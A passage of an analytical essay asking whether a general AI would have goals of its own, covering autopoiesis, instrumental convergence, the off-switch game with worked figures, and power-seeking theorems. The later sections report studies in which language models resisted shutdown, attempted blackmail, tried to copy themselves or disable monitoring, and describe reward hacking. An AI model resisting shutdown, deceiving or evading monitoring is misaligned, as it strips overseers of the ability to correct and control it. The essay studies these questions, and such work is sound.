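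Bruiger is less sure of the first step than the list suggests. In 2018 he called it "questionable" whether a tool could have the abilities people want from AGI without full autonomy. In one of the 2021 papers, his first open question is whether an AGI could exist that is not an agent, and he states that superintelligent tools can exist. The argument above is therefore stronger than what he sometimes defends, but it is the version that would show that an AGI's goals must differ from ours.

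### How a cell maintains itself

The term "autopoiesis", for this kind of self-production, comes from Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains it with a single free-living cell, in which three processes depend on one another:

- **Synthesis:** the cell's metabolism makes large molecules, such as proteins and fats.
- **Internal conditions:** proteins work only once they have folded into the right shape, and fats only once they have assembled into membranes. Both need the right chemical conditions inside the cell.
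- **Transport:** proteins in the membrane maintain those conditions by letting nutrients in and moving waste out.

The membrane and its transport proteins are also products of synthesis and folding, so the process is circular. If one part stops for long, the others stop too. Jaeger calls this organisational closure. Only the organisation is closed, since the cell needs a constant supply of matter and energy from outside. A candle flame needs one too, but it doesn't make its own wax or wick.

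A cell has goals because it can fail. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces the distinction between good and bad back to the cell membrane, which admits food and keeps out poison. A swimming bacterium also acts on this distinction, although nobody gave it that task. When it senses that food is getting scarcer or poison stronger, it changes direction until conditions improve.

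*A Matter of Time* (2026) describes goal-directedness of this kind as a bias towards whatever keeps the system going, rather than a target set by a designer or a conscious intention. This notion requires much less than Abel and Ho's, in which a goal is a representation that combines with new knowledge. A bacterium could have a goal in the first sense without being able to represent anything. *A Matter of Time* also allows that a system can be autonomous without a rich form of agency, and that some self-maintaining systems mostly just restore themselves after a disturbance. A system therefore needs more than autopoietic self-maintenance to have the kind of goals that people worry about in an AGI.

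### Three conclusions from the same biology

Jaeger lists three differences between organisms and algorithms. The first is autopoiesis, which lets organisms set their own goals. Jaeger counts an algorithm's target as imposed from outside, even when it is very abstract, such as finding patterns in text to complete phrases.

The second difference is embodiment, by which he means that an organism has no software that could be separated from its hardware and run elsewhere. Engineers keep the two apart so that one computer can run many programs, and anyone can store a program, erase it and load it again without affecting how it performs. In a cell, the enzymes that read the DNA are built from instructions in the DNA, and their folding depends on conditions that the DNA doesn't specify.

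The third difference is that algorithms work in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, where every problem comes with a defined starting point, end point and set of possible steps. Organisms live in what he called a large world, where information is scarce and sometimes misleading, so they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it.

Only autopoiesis bears directly on where goals come from. Jaeger doubts that a computer could ever maintain itself, because its software is separate from its hardware. He thinks general intelligence requires a system that can maintain itself, because of the large world. He therefore concludes that AGI is extremely unlikely within the present algorithmic framework. Bruiger fears that people who pursue full generality will end up making an organism, while Jaeger expects them to go on making tools and never reach generality.

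Heylighen starts from the same biology but thinks language models already show remarkable intelligence. He calls them allopoietic, meaning they produce something other than themselves, and "allotelic", meaning they get their goals from others. A data centre needs electricity and cooling, but its staff maintain both, and neither affects the model's decisions. If the power failed, the model would simply stop. Training gives it what Heylighen calls acquired preferences, such as a preference for helpful answers, but these serve no drive of its own. He concludes that we needn't worry about language models wanting to dominate or exterminate us, because natural selection produced such desires in animals that competed for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful.

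Part of Heylighen's argument fits chatbots better than other systems. He points out that a language model does nothing between prompts, so there is no ongoing process to disturb. But software can keep prompting a model for days to complete a long task, which creates an ongoing process, though not one that makes its own parts. A system might also protect itself as a means to an assigned goal. Heylighen's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about what a model values for its own sake than as a prediction of everything it will do.

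If he is right about both the intelligence and the missing drive, Bruiger's first premise is doubtful, because a system could become more general without becoming more like an organism.

### Does general intelligence require autonomy?

Bruiger bases the first premise mainly on what people want from AGI. They hope for a machine that does more than humans can, without supervision and perhaps in ways nobody can follow. It is hard to see how such a machine could also wait for instructions at every step.

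In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) develops this idea into a trade-off between attributes that make an agent safe, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, and those that make it capable, including autonomy, self-motivation, creativity and lifelong learning. Minai thinks that even a robot waiter would need all the capable attributes, or it would keep making bad choices and asking for help. But a creative planner can plan a deception, and an agent that never stops learning may lose the "factory settings" that made it behave well. He concludes that perfect alignment, a complete match with human norms and preferences, is impossible for such agents. The most we can hope for is "bounded alignment", in which almost everyone affected by the agent finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time. We expect about the same of well-behaved people and trained animals.

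The robot waiter example is not enough to support Minai's conclusion. The robot has to set many goals for itself, such as finding a clean glass or calming an angry customer, but these are only means to waiting tables. Being able to deceive also doesn't imply wanting to, just as every pharmacist could poison the customers but hardly any want to. Minai does say that self-preservation underlies the drives of any generally intelligent agent, but his evidence comes from animals, all of which evolved. Some of his arguments against perfect alignment, such as the point that people disagree about values, have nothing to do with autonomy.

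Lifelong learning is the most serious part of Minai's argument, because an agent that keeps learning could change its values after its makers release it. Those values could change for better or worse, and Minai concludes that AGI agents may or may not be benevolent. That is a good reason not to count on their goals matching ours, but it doesn't show that they can't match.

The deeper problem is that "autonomous" can mean two things. A space probe near Saturn has to wait more than an hour for a signal from Earth, so it must deal with surprises by itself. It operates autonomously, but it still studies the moons that its engineers chose. Jaeger grants that algorithms can have this sort of autonomy. The other sort is autonomy about ends, the freedom to decide what to pursue. General intelligence plausibly requires operating without supervision, and self-maintenance plausibly matters for autonomy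 about ends. If the word changes its meaning between Bruiger's first premise and his second, the conclusion doesn't follow. Müller and Cannon found the same kind of fault in the argument for existential risk, where "intelligence" changed its meaning.

Repairing the argument would require showing that a general intelligence needs ends of its own. The best attempt starts from relevance. Bruiger asks on what basis an agent could decide how to divide up the world, if not its own preferences. Jaeger describes a regress in which a system must pick out what is relevant before it can solve a problem in a large world. But picking out what is relevant is itself a problem, with its own relevant and irrelevant facts. Organisms avoid this regress because their needs determine what is relevant to them. A hungry man walking down a street notices the bakery, and a man with a toothache notices the dentist's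 sign. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about learning. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, and an agent's needs determine which resemblances matter.

Heylighen accepts nearly all of this but thinks language models avoid the problem, because they learned what is relevant from texts written by people with needs. A model helping to plan an outdoor wedding in Ireland will suggest a tent, though it has no need to stay dry itself. So relevance may depend on somebody's needs without depending on the system's own.

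A system that borrows its sense of what is relevant from human writing might fail in situations that nobody has written about. Heylighen mentions early results in which AI agents did much worse than humans on open-ended research questions. But this could have many causes, including a lack of practical experience, and it isn't evidence that the agents did worse because they had no need to stay alive.

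One could also make the first premise true by definition. Jaeger adopts a list of seven abilities that make up general intelligence, including defining and adjusting one's own goals. Minai defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment, and adds that the agent does so on its own behalf. Legg and Hutter's definition has no such requirement. Present systems may already meet a modest version of their definition, since people can use them for help with practically any topic.

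Jaeger would answer that this is only mimicry. In 2023 he wrote that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity, and that there are no double meanings in a system that only manipulates symbols. But chatbots can now give a decent explanation of a pun. Jaeger can still deny that the chatbot understands the joke, but then his claim is about what goes on inside the system and no longer about what the system can do.

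Bruiger's advice also counts against the premise. He recommends building tools instead of agents, and cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that a collection of AI services could perform a fully general range of tasks without any of them being a general agent. Bruiger says Drexler's argument is indirect and doesn't prove the claim. But if Drexler is right, general ability doesn't require an autonomous system.

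### Could a machine maintain itself?

If full autonomy requires self-maintenance and no machine could maintain itself, the argument would imply that a fully general AI is impossible. So the prospect of an AGI with goals of its own depends on whether people could build an artificial system that maintains itself.

Bruiger seems to have become more open to this. In 2018 he described embodiment as the result of a long history of selection that "may be impossible to duplicate". By 2021 he could conceive of a robot that assembles, maintains and reconfigures its own body, and even of one with goals related to its own well-being. He still saw a difference from organisms, whose cells can each repair and reconfigure themselves. He also quotes the biologists Ebrahimkhani and Levin, who see no reason in principle why future "biobots", small machines made of living cells, couldn't have the same agency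 as organisms that evolved.

Jaeger accepts that a computer can imitate autopoiesis, since researchers have long known how to create self-producing patterns in simple simulated worlds. But he doubts that any simulation could capture everything a living system can do. To be truly autopoietic, he thinks, a program would have to build its own hardware to suit its own goals, using materials far more flexible than any we have. If AGI is ever created, he expects it to come from a biology laboratory. Heylighen also thinks that a robot body would not be enough, because it consists mostly of hard, inert parts that need nothing except a charged battery. But he doesn't limit feeling, or the drive behind it, to biological organisms. He says only that we are nowhere near building anything as complex and sensitive as a living organism.

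*OpenLife* (2026), a work on artificial life about agents built on language models, defines autonomy less strictly. It counts an agent as having life-like autonomy if it acts in ways that contribute to its own continued existence. An agent that sold translations online and used the income to rent its server would meet this definition, at least if it stopped running when the money ran out. It would fail Jaeger's test, because it makes neither its chips nor its code.

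The lower bar may be the important one in a dispute about goals. A cell has something to lose because it will stop existing unless it does certain things, and the translating agent is in a similar position. The resemblance is imperfect, because someone could keep a copy of the agent and restart it after a bad month, while a cell has no backup. But this only makes the agent less precarious than the cell, and engineers could presumably make an agent more precarious if they had a reason to.

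Designers might even choose self-maintenance as a goal. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) proposes that an AGI should have built-in core directives, which could include maintaining its energy supply, protecting the integrity of its computations or fulfilling some basic programmed purpose. Its other motives, such as a drive to learn, would grow out of these. In this proposal, safety depends on which directives the designers choose and how well those directives match human values.

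It isn't obvious whether such a directive would be the system's own goal or an assigned one. Suppose a biologist assembles a living cell from bottled chemicals. She chose its organisation, but once it is running, it maintains itself exactly as other cells do. It would be strange to say that a natural cell beside it has a goal of its own while this one has only hers. If the artificial cell's goal is its own, then a system's own goal can be one that somebody deliberately gave it. A designer might then also give a self-maintaining system a lasting concern for people, which could be as much its own as its concern for itself. Bruiger's division between tools with our goals and agents with their own doesn't account for such a system.

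### Goals that nobody assigned

The claim that all other systems have only their makers' goals also needs qualifying, because a system may have a goal that its makers never wanted, even if that goal doesn't arise from the system's own needs.

Heylighen describes what engineers call reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole in the measure of success it learns from. Suppose engineers train a cleaning robot by rewarding it whenever its camera sees no dirt. The robot learns to park facing a white wall. It has learned to seek a view without dirt, which neither helps it survive nor matches the engineers' goal of clean floors.

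If Bruiger replied that the robot is carrying out its engineers' mistake, "its makers' goals" would cover anything that results from what the makers did, including results they would hate. He acknowledges that neural networks are the "tricky part" and asks when a program could acquire an objective different from its programmer's. In 2018 he warned about machines that develop independently of human intentions without being autopoietic. Such machines are hard to fit into a scheme in which everything that isn't an organism does what its makers want.

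Similarly, even if Heylighen is right that language models have no goals of their own, it doesn't follow that they pursue only what people intend. He doesn't claim that it does, and he worries that a model trying to help might take unethical steps, such as looking for material to blackmail a boss who is about to fire the user.

### Is survival the only final goal of living things?

Bruiger's third premise says that an organism's only final goal is its own existence and that all its other goals serve this one. Pacific salmon are an awkward case for this premise because they swim up a river, spawn and die within weeks. If a salmon's only final goal were its own existence, it would do better to stay in the sea. Bruiger suggests that we needn't treat reproduction as a goal, since it is a condition for metabolism to continue, but the metabolism that continues is the offspring's.

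Elsewhere he says that an organism's purposes primarily concern its own well-being "or that of its kind", which is a much broader goal. He also notes that cells are programmed to die after a certain number of divisions, and that a cell that fails to die is malignant. So the cell, the standard example of autopoiesis, isn't always organised to keep itself in existence. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) finds agendas at every scale of living matter, which makes it even harder to say whose existence is supposed to be the one final goal.

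Jaeger calls survival the primary goal rather than the only one, and he discusses the exceptions in a footnote. He explains most self-sacrifice by inclusive fitness, the idea that a tendency to die for others can spread if they are relatives who carry the same genes. He treats suicide as a special human case and notes how much effort it takes to overcome the instinct to survive.

Inclusive fitness may explain why self-sacrifice evolved, but not what the person making the sacrifice wants. A woman who jumps into a river to save a stranger's child wants the child to live. She isn't trying to spread her genes, and she may know that she will probably drown. People have also died for religions, countries and political causes, often without benefiting their relatives.

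On Heylighen's account of evolution, humans have many final goals, which arose because they helped our ancestors survive, but survival isn't the purpose of each one. An animal can't test every action by seeing whether it dies, so animals evolved internal stand-ins for natural selection. Heylighen calls these vicarious selectors, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can work. Pain, curiosity and attachment to others serve similar functions. The animal pursues whatever these selectors favour, which usually, but not always, keeps it alive. People drink diet cola for the sweetness even though it contains almost no energy. The selectors often conflict, and no overall measure determines which one prevails.

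Bruiger admits that humans sometimes pursue goals contrary to their survival, but replies that, like other organisms, we are still very much motivated by our bodily existence. That is true of most people most of the time, but his argument needs survival to be the only final goal, and a single person who knowingly dies for a stranger refutes that. A weaker premise would fit the facts better, namely that systems that maintain themselves usually have some goals that tend to keep them, or others of their kind, in existence.

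### Whose survival?

Even if survival were the only final goal of every self-maintaining system, we should be careful about concluding that an AGI's goals could not be ours. Humans maintain themselves too, so an AGI's goal would then differ from a human's only in whom it benefits, as Anna's and Ben's goals do in the lifeboat case.

An autonomous system's goals would be its own in the same sense that your neighbour's goals are, and neighbours can still cooperate. Bruiger allows that artificial agents might want to live and work together in harmony in an extended society, as humans do, but he adds that human history gives us little reason to count on it. His warning is sensible, and it applies to conflict between people too.

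An artificial agent could still need very different things from us to survive. Minai points out that AGI agents might face none of the hazards that animals face, might have no family ties, might not age as we do, and might be able to copy their own minds. A machine that runs on electricity has no use for bread, and it might have no reason to avoid air pollution that would kill us. These differences are a good reason to expect some of its goals to differ from ours in content, but they come from how the machine is built. A self-maintaining system built more like an animal would have more of an animal's needs. Minai recommends building AGI agents more like animals so that they and humans can understand each other better. He also wants to teach such agents values in stages from the beginning, as parents do with children.

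Bruiger expects little from this kind of upbringing. In 2018 he wrote that we could pass on our values to an autonomous AI only as adults do to children, governments to citizens, or masters to animals and slaves. These cases differ widely. A slave may obey out of fear and keep different aims, while children often grow up to hold their parents' values sincerely. A sheepdog maintains itself just as a wolf does, but centuries of breeding have given it a strong urge to herd sheep, which helps the farmer but does little for the dog's survival.

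Bruiger objects that a superintelligent agent could override its conditioning much more easily than we override ours. Perhaps it could, but it would need a motive, and an agent that had really come to care about people would have a motive to go on caring. Totschnig's general AI, which revises its goals as it learns, might drop the goal of caring about people, but that change would come from reflection, not from the fact that it maintains itself.

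Despite these objections, if an AI's continued existence depends on what it does, and it is organised to preserve itself, then it has at least one goal that its makers can't replace just by giving it a new task. That goal could bring it into conflict with people who need the same resources or want to switch it off. The AI could also have other final goals, which might include the welfare of particular people, as most parents' goals do. Nobody has shown that a system must maintain itself to be generally intelligent, so whether any AGI will meet these conditions depends on what people build.

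## Would a system without a living body try to preserve itself?

A chess program doesn't have to maintain itself as a cell does, but it can't win games while it is off, so a program that is good at finding ways to win might find a reason to stay on. Self-preservation can come from a system's own needs or from its usefulness for some other goal. The two can look alike from outside, but an animal keeps avoiding danger even when it has nothing else to do, while a machine that stays on only for a task should have no reason to resist being turned off once the task is finished.

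*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) uses Aristotle to explain why a system might preserve itself for the sake of a task. An oak tree grows and reproduces by nature, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it that way. Fourie classes AI systems with beds because their purposes also come from people. But a purpose that people impose still creates requirements. A plank must be strong enough to hold a sleeper if it is to serve as a bed. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. If people give an AI system a goal that takes weeks to reach, staying in operation can be a requirement of the same kind.

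### From chess to self-protection

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless people designed it very carefully. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, bases the argument on economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting fuel. An AI that could inspect and improve itself would have a reason to remove such flaws. According to a well-known theorem, an agent without them acts as if it maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A future in which the chess robot is off contains no chess and has very low utility, so the robot will act to prevent it.

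*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the example to a case where the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it. The robot then has a reason to kill him, because its goal gives no negative weight to murder.

Omohundro called tendencies like this "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble later, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Under Bostrom's own thesis of instrumental convergence, an agent has this reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future and it could help achieve that goal by continuing to exist.

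Bostrom adds that survival may matter less to software than to people, because software can make exact copies of itself. It would matter more that some system with the same goal keeps running. An agent might then accept shutdown if a copy took over but resist being replaced by a system with a different goal.

### The coffee robot in numbers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, which is worth 1 point, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It can disable its off switch first, but doing so loses 0.02 points. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, its expected score is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A robot that chooses the higher expected score disables the switch, even though it has no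 fear of death.

The result depends on the numbers. If the chance of a switch-off were only 1%, leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.99, and the robot wouldn't disable it. If an identical robot were waiting to take over, leaving the switch alone would be worth 1, which is Bostrom's point about copies.

The robot's choice also depends on why people use the switch. Suppose they switch the robot off only when the delivery would do harm, for instance because the coffee contains milk and the drinker is allergic to it. A harmful delivery is worth −1. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.90, because the coffee arrives in nine cases out of ten and nothing happens in the tenth. Disabling it is now worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) − 0.02 = 0.78, so the robot leaves it alone.

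Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the general case with Russell as a co-author. Their robot wants whatever is good for a particular person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. Its incentive to let the person decide is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

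- $U$ is the value of the planned action to the person, which the robot can only estimate.
- $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead when the value is $U$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything the robot considers possible.
- The 0 is the value of the robot switching itself off.

In the milk example, letting the person decide is worth 0.90 and acting at once is worth 0.80 before subtracting the loss from disabling the switch, so $\Delta$ is 0.10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person always decides correctly. It is positive if the robot also thinks its action could be either good or bad.

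The robot has to treat the person's decision as information. If a cleaner unplugs it one time in ten because she needs the socket, that switch-off has nothing to do with milk. The table adds this case and one in which the person sometimes makes the wrong decision.

| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee always good, 10% chance of a switch-off | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Coffee harmful 10% of the time, person always decides correctly | 0.90 | 0.78 |
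| Coffee harmful 10% of the time, cleaner unplugs at random | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Coffee harmful 10% of the time, person wrong 20% of the time | 0.70 | 0.78 |

With these numbers, the robot leaves the switch alone as long as the person is wrong less than 12% of the time. If it were certain that the coffee was good, it would tolerate an error rate of only up to 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that low tolerance can be sensible. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

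*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person who first sends a signal about what she prefers, which the robot uses to estimate what she values. The paper confirms that if her rationality is limited and she makes mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. But according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain will defer to the person so much that it is no longer useful.

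None of this would stop Omohundro's chess robot from resisting shutdown. Its goal is to play chess, not to do what the roboticist values, so his attempt to unplug it gives it no evidence about whether its plan is good. The calculation shows that a system can have a goal for which resisting shutdown is usually a mistake, but someone has to give it that goal.

### Does a goal come with a drive to optimise?

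Bruiger objects that a machine won't necessarily act to stay on just because it can't reach its goal while it is off. Somebody must also give it what he calls the meta-goal of optimising, which means not letting anything obstruct its goal. He adds that a machine with no concept of its own existence won't protect that existence unless someone tells it to.

He is right that the argument needs this premise, which in the coffee example is the rule that the robot picks the higher number. But the same rule makes the robot take the shorter corridor and avoid the wet floor, and without something like it, the robot would be bad at delivering coffee. The rule will therefore apply to the switch too, even without an instruction about survival, unless the builders add something to prevent it.

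The robot doesn't need much of a concept of its own existence either. It only has to predict that the coffee won't arrive if someone presses the switch. Deep Blue represented nothing beyond the chessboard, but a system that could run an office would be able to predict what a power switch does. Fourie agrees with Bruiger that an AI's goals come from outside it, but expects such goals to produce tendencies towards self-preservation.

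A weaker version of Bruiger's objection is more convincing, namely that a machine can pursue a goal without pursuing it as far as possible. If someone told the coffee robot to make the delivery at least 85% likely, it would leave the switch alone because its 90% chance of success is good enough. Builders could set such limits, but they would often have a reason not to. Chin (2026) points out in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for a long project. The danger is that an agent good at overcoming setbacks will treat a person's correction as another one.

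### What training selects for

Unlike Bruiger, who argues from what a machine is, Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* from how people make AI systems. Like Heylighen, he contrasts natural selection with the way people select AI systems for usefulness. He focuses on training, which adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its performance on tasks such as predicting text or following instructions. Training never rewards an individual system for continuing to exist.

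Drexler also doubts that there is always an individual to preserve. A single application may call on dozens of models for a few seconds each. A fleet of robots can share what each one learns, so the knowledge lasts even if individual robots don't. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry, a philosopher who cites Drexler, distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which stay with them in every situation and involve a sense of self, from the "goals" of digital systems, which are narrow targets that depend on the context.

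Drexler allows that an AI system could protect itself if it were trained or designed in a particular way, or if it learned to imitate people who want to live. He calls this contingent agency, because it depends on conditions that developers could change. A sheep bred for docility still runs from wolves because its wild ancestors had to. A language model has no wild ancestors, but it may still learn to protect itself because people who feared death wrote its training text.

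He also points out that instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals. A model asked for a plan can work out what someone with a given goal would do without adopting that goal. *The Resource Frame*, the revised version of his essay from January 2026, states that arguments for instrumental convergence are correct given their conditions. It adds that a single capable design that stays under control would refute the claim that every sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous agent.

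Drexler's answer is a good argument against the claim that a general intelligence must try to preserve itself. It is less helpful for predicting what AI systems will do, because people may also build systems that do try to preserve themselves. On a mailing list where the essay was shared, John Clark replied that AIs had already used blackmail to avoid being turned off. Such cases don't refute Drexler's theory, which allows for them, but they do show that an AI system can try to preserve itself without an evolutionary history.

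A more serious reply is that training can reward something close to self-preservation without aiming at it. An agent that carries out a month of biological experiments can't plan every step in advance, because each result changes what it should do next. It has to keep working towards the goal and find another approach whenever something blocks it. In the discussion of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant replies that a system might succeed at long tasks without any of its main components wanting a long-term result. Even then, the system as a whole could still resist an interruption.

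Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* discusses Dan Hendrycks's argument that AIs will go through natural selection and so acquire instincts for self-preservation and dominance. This would conflict with Drexler's account if systems spread through their own efforts to keep running. But if they spread because customers chose them, resisting being switched off would presumably be a disadvantage.

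### Does staying on always leave more options?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks what we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about what it wants. He assumes only that it maximises expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others. He treats its preferences as random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

At any point, there are various plans that the agent could follow, and each plan gives every possible outcome a certain probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery and says that an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger range of lotteries. An agent that no longer exists has only one, namely whatever happens without it. If it stayed on, it could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have others to choose from as well. So

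$$\mathcal{L}(\text{off}) \subseteq \mathcal{L}(\text{on}) \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(\text{on})} u(l) \;\geq\; \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(\text{off})} u(l)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of available lotteries and $u(l)$ is the expected utility of lottery $l$. In words, having extra options can't make the agent's best option worse. If staying on adds at least one lottery, an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose to stay on than not. If staying on lets it shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, it is almost certain to do so, and it would be willing to pay some cost for this.

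One objection is that power is useful almost by definition. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that if "power" means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, its usefulness is not an interesting discovery. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what an agent would give up or risk to gain power. Still, he recognises that real choices rarely add options without taking any away. For example, a robot that disables its off switch may lose its owner's trust and, as a result, its access to the building.

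Tarsney also proves that no ranking by power can predict every choice. For example, a canteen might offer four dishes and have two buttons. The first button removes one dish of your choice and serves one of the other three at random. The second serves a dish of your choice with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6. Someone who likes everything except liver should press the first button, which guarantees a good meal, because the second would leave a 1/6 chance of liver. Someone who likes only the soup should press the second, which gives a 1/2 chance of soup instead of 1/3. Ranking the buttons by power therefore wouldn't let us predict which one a stranger will press.

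These limits would matter less for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since an agent with nearly any set of preferences would want to be able to bring about almost any outcome. In a world with many powerful people and AI systems, where seeking power takes resources and is risky, Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what an agent will do.

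Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already challenged the use of earlier mathematical results to support fears of catastrophe. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* adopts Gallow's distinction between the claim that power would be useful for many goals and the further claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. Tarsney mainly addresses the first claim. He does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and an agent could also be strongly averse to seeking power. His analysis gives a reason to expect self-preservation when we know nothing about a system's goals, but developers try to make sure they know something about those goals.

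### Shutdown and replacement in the laboratory

Chin reviews three sets of experiments on how language models behave when they face shutdown or replacement. In a 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment, the AI company Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in a simulated firm, each with an ordinary business task and access to the firm's emails. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to achieve its goal. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail the executive. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made blackmail less common but didn't stop it. Anthropic said it hadn't seen such behaviour in real use.

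Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, used a simpler test in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 often prevented the shutdown, though much less often when instructed to allow it. Chin reports that Claude and Gemini models almost always complied in the same conditions, but contradicts this later in the review. In October, Palisade made it clearer that accepting shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Most of the models resisted less, but the resistance didn't disappear. In December, Palisade also found some resistance in a test with a robot.

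The third set of tests, which Apollo Research published in December 2024, is slightly older. In these tests, OpenAI's o1 had a strongly worded goal and found messages saying that a new model would soon replace it. The table gives the main rates Chin reports.

| Test | Condition | Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, o3 | no instruction to allow shutdown | prevented shutdown | 79 of 100 runs |
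| Palisade, o3 | instruction to allow shutdown | prevented shutdown | 7 of 100 runs |
| Palisade, Grok 4 | shutdown takes priority over everything | interfered with shutdown | about 90% |
| Apollo, o1 | strong goal, replacement planned | tried to copy itself | about 2% |
| Apollo, o1 | strong goal | tried to disable monitoring | about 5% |
| Apollo, o1 | no strong goal | tried to disable monitoring | under 1% |
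| Anthropic, Claude | before extra safety training | attempted blackmail | 65% |
| Anthropic, Claude | after extra safety training | attempted blackmail | 19% |

We can't compare these rates to judge how strongly each model tends to preserve itself, because the tests used different scenarios and counted different behaviours as resistance. All three groups also designed their tests to bring out rare behaviour. Apollo, for instance, tested whether o1 could scheme, not how often it would do so in normal use.

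### Motive, imitation or confusion?

Chin concludes that the behaviour follows from a goal, an environment and a set of available actions, as instrumental convergence predicts, and not from an inner will to exist. The o1 results fit this, since o1 tried to disable monitoring less often without the strong goal. In the maths test, too, o3 had work left to do when the shutdown was due. But Palisade also found that models resisted more when the researchers told them they would never run again, which is harder to explain. If a model's only goal is to finish the current problems, it shouldn't matter whether it runs again later. The models may have had some further goal, or taken "never" to mean that nobody would finish the problems.

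Imitation explains this finding more easily, because in human writing a permanent end is much more frightening than a temporary one. The blackmail scenario, with its affair and its deadline, also resembles the plot of a thriller. The 2026 training that reduced Claude's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% included fictional stories about well-behaved AIs as well as examples of safety principles. We would expect this drop if the models had partly learned from stories how an AI behaves, but the training may also have changed Claude's goals.

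Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test. This suggests that the models were not only playing a part, although a model that suspects a test may simply behave better. A model could also imitate people without knowing that it is doing so. A child who picks up a parent's fear of dogs really does avoid dogs, and a model that had picked up a fear of shutdown from its training text could really resist being shut down.

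The maths test may also have confused the models, because a model that had to solve all the problems couldn't do so if it allowed the shutdown. A single clear instruction reduced o3's resistance from 79 runs to 7, which suggests that much of it came from uncertainty about which instruction took priority. Grok 4's rate of about 90% is difficult to explain this way, because the instructions had already made the priority clear. Palisade suggests that reinforcement learning on maths and coding may have taught models to get round obstacles, because it mainly rewards correct final answers. A model trained this way could fully understand the instruction and still give it too little weight.

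Two changes to the maths test would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could schedule the shutdown for after the last problem, when staying on no longer helps with the task. A model that still resisted would be imitating human fear or would have some goal beyond the maths. Researchers could also leave the model running but take away the remaining problems. A model that blocked this as often as it blocked the shutdown would be protecting its task rather than itself.

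## Are the goals of trained systems likely to differ from human goals?

We can't tell from the shutdown experiments whether the models were protecting a task, imitating people who fear death or misreading their instructions. Researchers face the same difficulty with any other goal a model seems to have. Under the orthogonality thesis, a machine could have human goals or very different ones, so we have to look at how people make AI systems to judge which is more likely.

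Developers train a language model in stages, first to predict the next word in billions of documents, most of which people wrote. They then collect people's ratings of its answers and adjust the model so that it gives more of the answers people like. They also reward many models for completing tasks, such as solving maths problems. Developers can see how each stage changes what the model does, but it is much harder to tell what goals, if any, the model acquires.

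### Counting possible minds

All humans have the same kind of brain, similar bodies and a long shared ancestry, so their minds are very similar compared with the full range of minds that could exist. Even a monk and a gangster both get hungry, recognise insults and would probably laugh at some of the same things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill us all, imagine intelligent birds that evolved to care deeply about the number of stones in their nests and consider thirteen correct and nine incorrect. In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book, two of the birds discuss whether aliens would have a sense of humour. One says an alien could learn which jokes birds find funny but would have no reason to be delighted by them, because the birds' sense of humour came from an unusual evolutionary history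 that most aliens wouldn't share. She thinks love and friendship might arise in quite a few evolved species because they seem less complicated. She is less hopeful about machines, since making one is so different from evolution.

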